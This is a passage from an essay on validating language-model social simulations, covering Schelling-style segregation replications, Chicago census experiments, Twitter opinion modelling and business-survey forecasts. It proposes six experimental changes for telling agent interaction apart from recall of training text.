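On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the program's own runs averaged 0.911 because they vary by chance, and the three language models averaged between 0.885 and 0.900. When residents in Schelling's model also had reasons to stay, such as the cost of moving, they reached the same separation at step 18 instead of step 12.

Language models can evidently replace the rules. But a model that had memorized how each classical experiment ends would also score well, so the match doesn't rule out recall. The comparison also doesn't meet the realism principle, because it uses another simulation as its standard.

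Zhang and colleagues applied Schelling's idea to Chicago, building 19,235 agents from the 2010 census and placing them in the city's 781 census tracts. Moving 15 per cent of households at random lowered the dissimilarity index between Black and white residents from the census figure of 0.835 to 0.716. After the agents had made their own moves for 15 steps, it had risen to 0.782, reversing about half of the drop. In a smaller part of the city, the index rose by 0.110 with the normal prompt but fell by 0.033 when the prompt left out race.

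Racial information in the prompt therefore drove the recovery. The model may have drawn on training text about Chicago or followed the agents' profiles, which included an ideal share of neighbours from the household's own group. Zhang and colleagues write that the preferences arose without any hand-coded rule, which is hard to reconcile with those profiles. Limits on moving also stopped the index from overshooting. A run with the same profiles but invented names for the groups and tracts would help distinguish the two explanations.

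A simple version of Schelling's rule, in which dissatisfied households chose the best available tract, reached 0.788, slightly closer to the census than the language model did. Unlike the rule, the language model also came close to the figures for Hispanic and Asian residents.

The platform's evidence about individuals comes from Twitter. Language models played 300 influential users in each of three debates, about MeToo, abortion and Black Lives Matter, using the users' real profiles and past tweets. They got the user's stance right 90 to 97 per cent of the time, but most of these users probably took the same side. On MeToo, the models had an average F1 score of 0.34, a measure that gives rare stances as much weight as common ones. A program that was right equally often by always giving the most common stance would score about 0.33.

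Adding the simulated users to 700 rule-based users raised the correlation between the group's predicted and real opinion over time in all 15 comparisons. However, people have written a great deal about these debates, so a model's training text may describe how opinion developed.

Forecasts of events after a model's training data ends can't rely on recall of the outcomes. Zhang and colleagues had 300 simulated manufacturers answer a monthly business survey for 32 months after the training data ended. The average error in forecasting the survey's index was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming no change. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 58.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for a market forecast. Those percentages fit 17 and 15 correct predictions in 29 months, so the simulation may have been right in only two more months. A similar forecast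 of American consumer confidence beat the best statistical model by a wider margin, with an error of 2.74 against 3.53, but covered only three months.

Even a long run of good forecasts of this kind would be weak evidence of interaction, because the simulated firms and households answer their surveys separately. Similarly, negotiations within the simulated American families barely improved predictions of their daily trips. Comparison with human data can show that a simulation gets the right answer without showing whether interaction between the agents produced it.

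### What simulations may claim

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 papers and found that many validated their simulations by whether behaviour looked plausible, or by measures only loosely connected to the mechanism being studied. One of them also co-wrote the critique of the naming experiment, so the two papers are not independent.

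Simulations had this problem before language models, because several mechanisms can produce the same social pattern. Schelling's model shows that mild preferences for similar neighbours are enough to separate two groups, but it leaves out structural racism and redlining, the denial of loans to certain neighbourhoods. Language models make validation harder because researchers can't readily trace why a model gave a particular answer, and because its training text includes the studies they want to reproduce.

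As a minimum standard, Larooij and Törnberg propose that a simulation be tested on the mechanism or outcome it is meant to explain, that the evidence come from people, and that the result hold over several runs. By this standard, if judges find a simulated mother's conversation believable, we still learn little about why she looks after the child rather than her brother doing so.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, also argue that researchers should limit their claims. Their main concern is that models behave like an "average persona". In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the popular human answers of 33, 50 and 66 but gave the less common ones much less often than people do. Of 21 papers they reviewed, 14 compared averages with some human benchmark, and only 9 also checked how much the agents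 varied. Most of those 9 found less variety than among people.

Where variety is too low, Wu and colleagues would allow claims about a group's general patterns, but not about exact frequencies or the histories of individual agents. In the differential order study, for example, researchers could say that relatives cooperated more than members of rival clans, but couldn't rely on the exact proportions or the story of one "elder".

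By Wu and colleagues' standard, the safest claims are those about general patterns. This standard is a sensible response to a lack of variety, but it doesn't protect against recall, which could most easily produce these same claims because textbooks and novels record general patterns. A model's training text certainly includes examples of relatives helping each other, but is much less likely to include how often they do so in a group of 18.

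### Six ways to separate interaction from recall

Suppose that agents in a simulation own tools and have limited lifespans. An older agent started each of them, and the prompt calls the younger one its "child". Shortly before an agent shuts down, it can give its tools to anyone, and most agents choose their "child". The two may have worked side by side and come to rely on each other. Or the model may have read thousands of stories in which parents leave property to their children. Six changes to the experiment would help to tell these explanations apart:

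| Change | Result that favours interaction | Result that favours recall |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the scenario | Tools still go to agents that helped the owner | The pattern disappears when the model no longer thinks of inheritance |
| Remove role words | Gifts stay the same without the word "child" | Gifts follow the word, even when it describes a stranger |
| Isolate the agents | An agent with no shared history has no favourite | It already chooses its "child" |
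| Change the payoffs | Gifts shift to whoever can now repay help | Gifts go to the "child" whatever the cost |
| Swap the model | A model that hasn't read about the pattern also produces it | Only models that have read about it produce it |
| Repeat the runs | Heirs vary and depend on earlier events | The same heirs inherit whatever happened earlier |

An experimenter could disguise the scenario by setting it in a computer network, with access keys instead of tools. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that superficial changes, such as unusual symbols, can hide a familiar structure. They would prefer an entirely new game, but then researchers would also need a new and correct theory of how people play it. A practical compromise is to ask a separate copy of the model what the disguised scenario resembles, and to discard the disguise if the copy identifies the original. The disguised version must also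 give agents the same information as the original, or the difference in information could explain a change in behaviour.

As with "sister" in the public goods game, the experimenter should vary the role word separately from the relationship. If the word "child" is moved to an unrelated agent, the word and the shared history point to different heirs. Each may well inherit the tools in some runs, and the proportions would show how strongly the word and the history influence the choice.

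Flint Ashery and colleagues' comparison of single agents with populations is a good model for an isolation test. The experimenter describes the situation to one agent, without any history, and asks who should get the tools. If a preference appears only in the group, the experimenter should also give a single agent an invented history as long as the group's, because the longer prompt might otherwise explain the difference.

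Changing the agents' payoffs is the strongest test when the mechanism would produce an unfamiliar result. In Schelling's model, if residents insist that nearly all their neighbours belong to their own group, hardly anyone is satisfied, so residents keep moving at random and the groups stay mixed. Agents acting out the model's well-known lesson, that groups separate, would separate anyway. Making the usual heir a little less useful is a weaker test, because the training text also describes parents who disinherit their children.

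Researchers can repeat a simulation with another model, but current models share much of their training text, so researchers can learn little from agreement between them. Flint Ashery and colleagues take differences between models as evidence of interaction, but each model could also have its own learned habits. A vintage model, trained on old text, would be more useful for testing some theories. Nearly all of Talkie's training text, for example, is older than Heider's and Schelling's theories, although the model performs poorly as an agent. A vintage model would not help with inheritance, because novelists have written about it in every period. To test inheritance, an experimenter could use a simple program that returns favours and has not been trained on any text. If its agents also left their tools to agents they had started, the rules of the simulation would be enough to explain the pattern.

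If two names in the naming experiment were equally good, ten runs would all end on the same one by chance only once in 512 times. Such a result would indicate a bias, and testing agents alone would show whether it began with individuals. Variation between runs doesn't prove that the agents are influencing one another, because a model's output is partly random and each run could reproduce a different familiar story. SocioVerse2 allows a better test, in which a researcher splits a run in two, changes one event in one branch and continues both. If a "child" regularly loses its inheritance after an early refusal to help, the agents' history is affecting the outcome.

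### When recalled behaviour is what matters

Someone who uses AI agents might reply that the distinction between interaction and recall doesn't matter in practice, because an agent that learned from novels to favour its "child" will also do so at work, and its owner will have to deal with the consequences. *The PIMMUR Principles* is compatible with this view, since it applies its standards to claims about human society and not to studies that describe how AI societies behave. People also make real choices based on what they have read. Barrie and Törnberg, for example, cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

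The reply is right for questions about the agents themselves. A company that wants to know whether its agents defer to one labelled "manager", or share a password with one labelled "sister", should test them with the prompts, tools and incentives they will have in use. Removing the role words would make that test worse, because the deployed agents will see those words.

The reply fails for questions about people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the helplessness of infants leads to families, or whether a housing policy would reduce segregation in Chicago. If the agents repeat what sociologists have already written, treating their agreement with sociology as new evidence counts the same evidence twice.

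The origin of the behaviour also matters for predicting what agents will do in new conditions and for changing what they do. Learned scripts depend on cues, and balanced groups became much rarer when agents no longer read labels for their relationships. A company that relied on stable alliances between its agents might therefore lose them by renaming a few database fields. If an agent gives its access keys to another agent because that agent is labelled its "child", changing the label may stop it, but if the cause is that the two have worked together for weeks, the company will have to change which agents work together.
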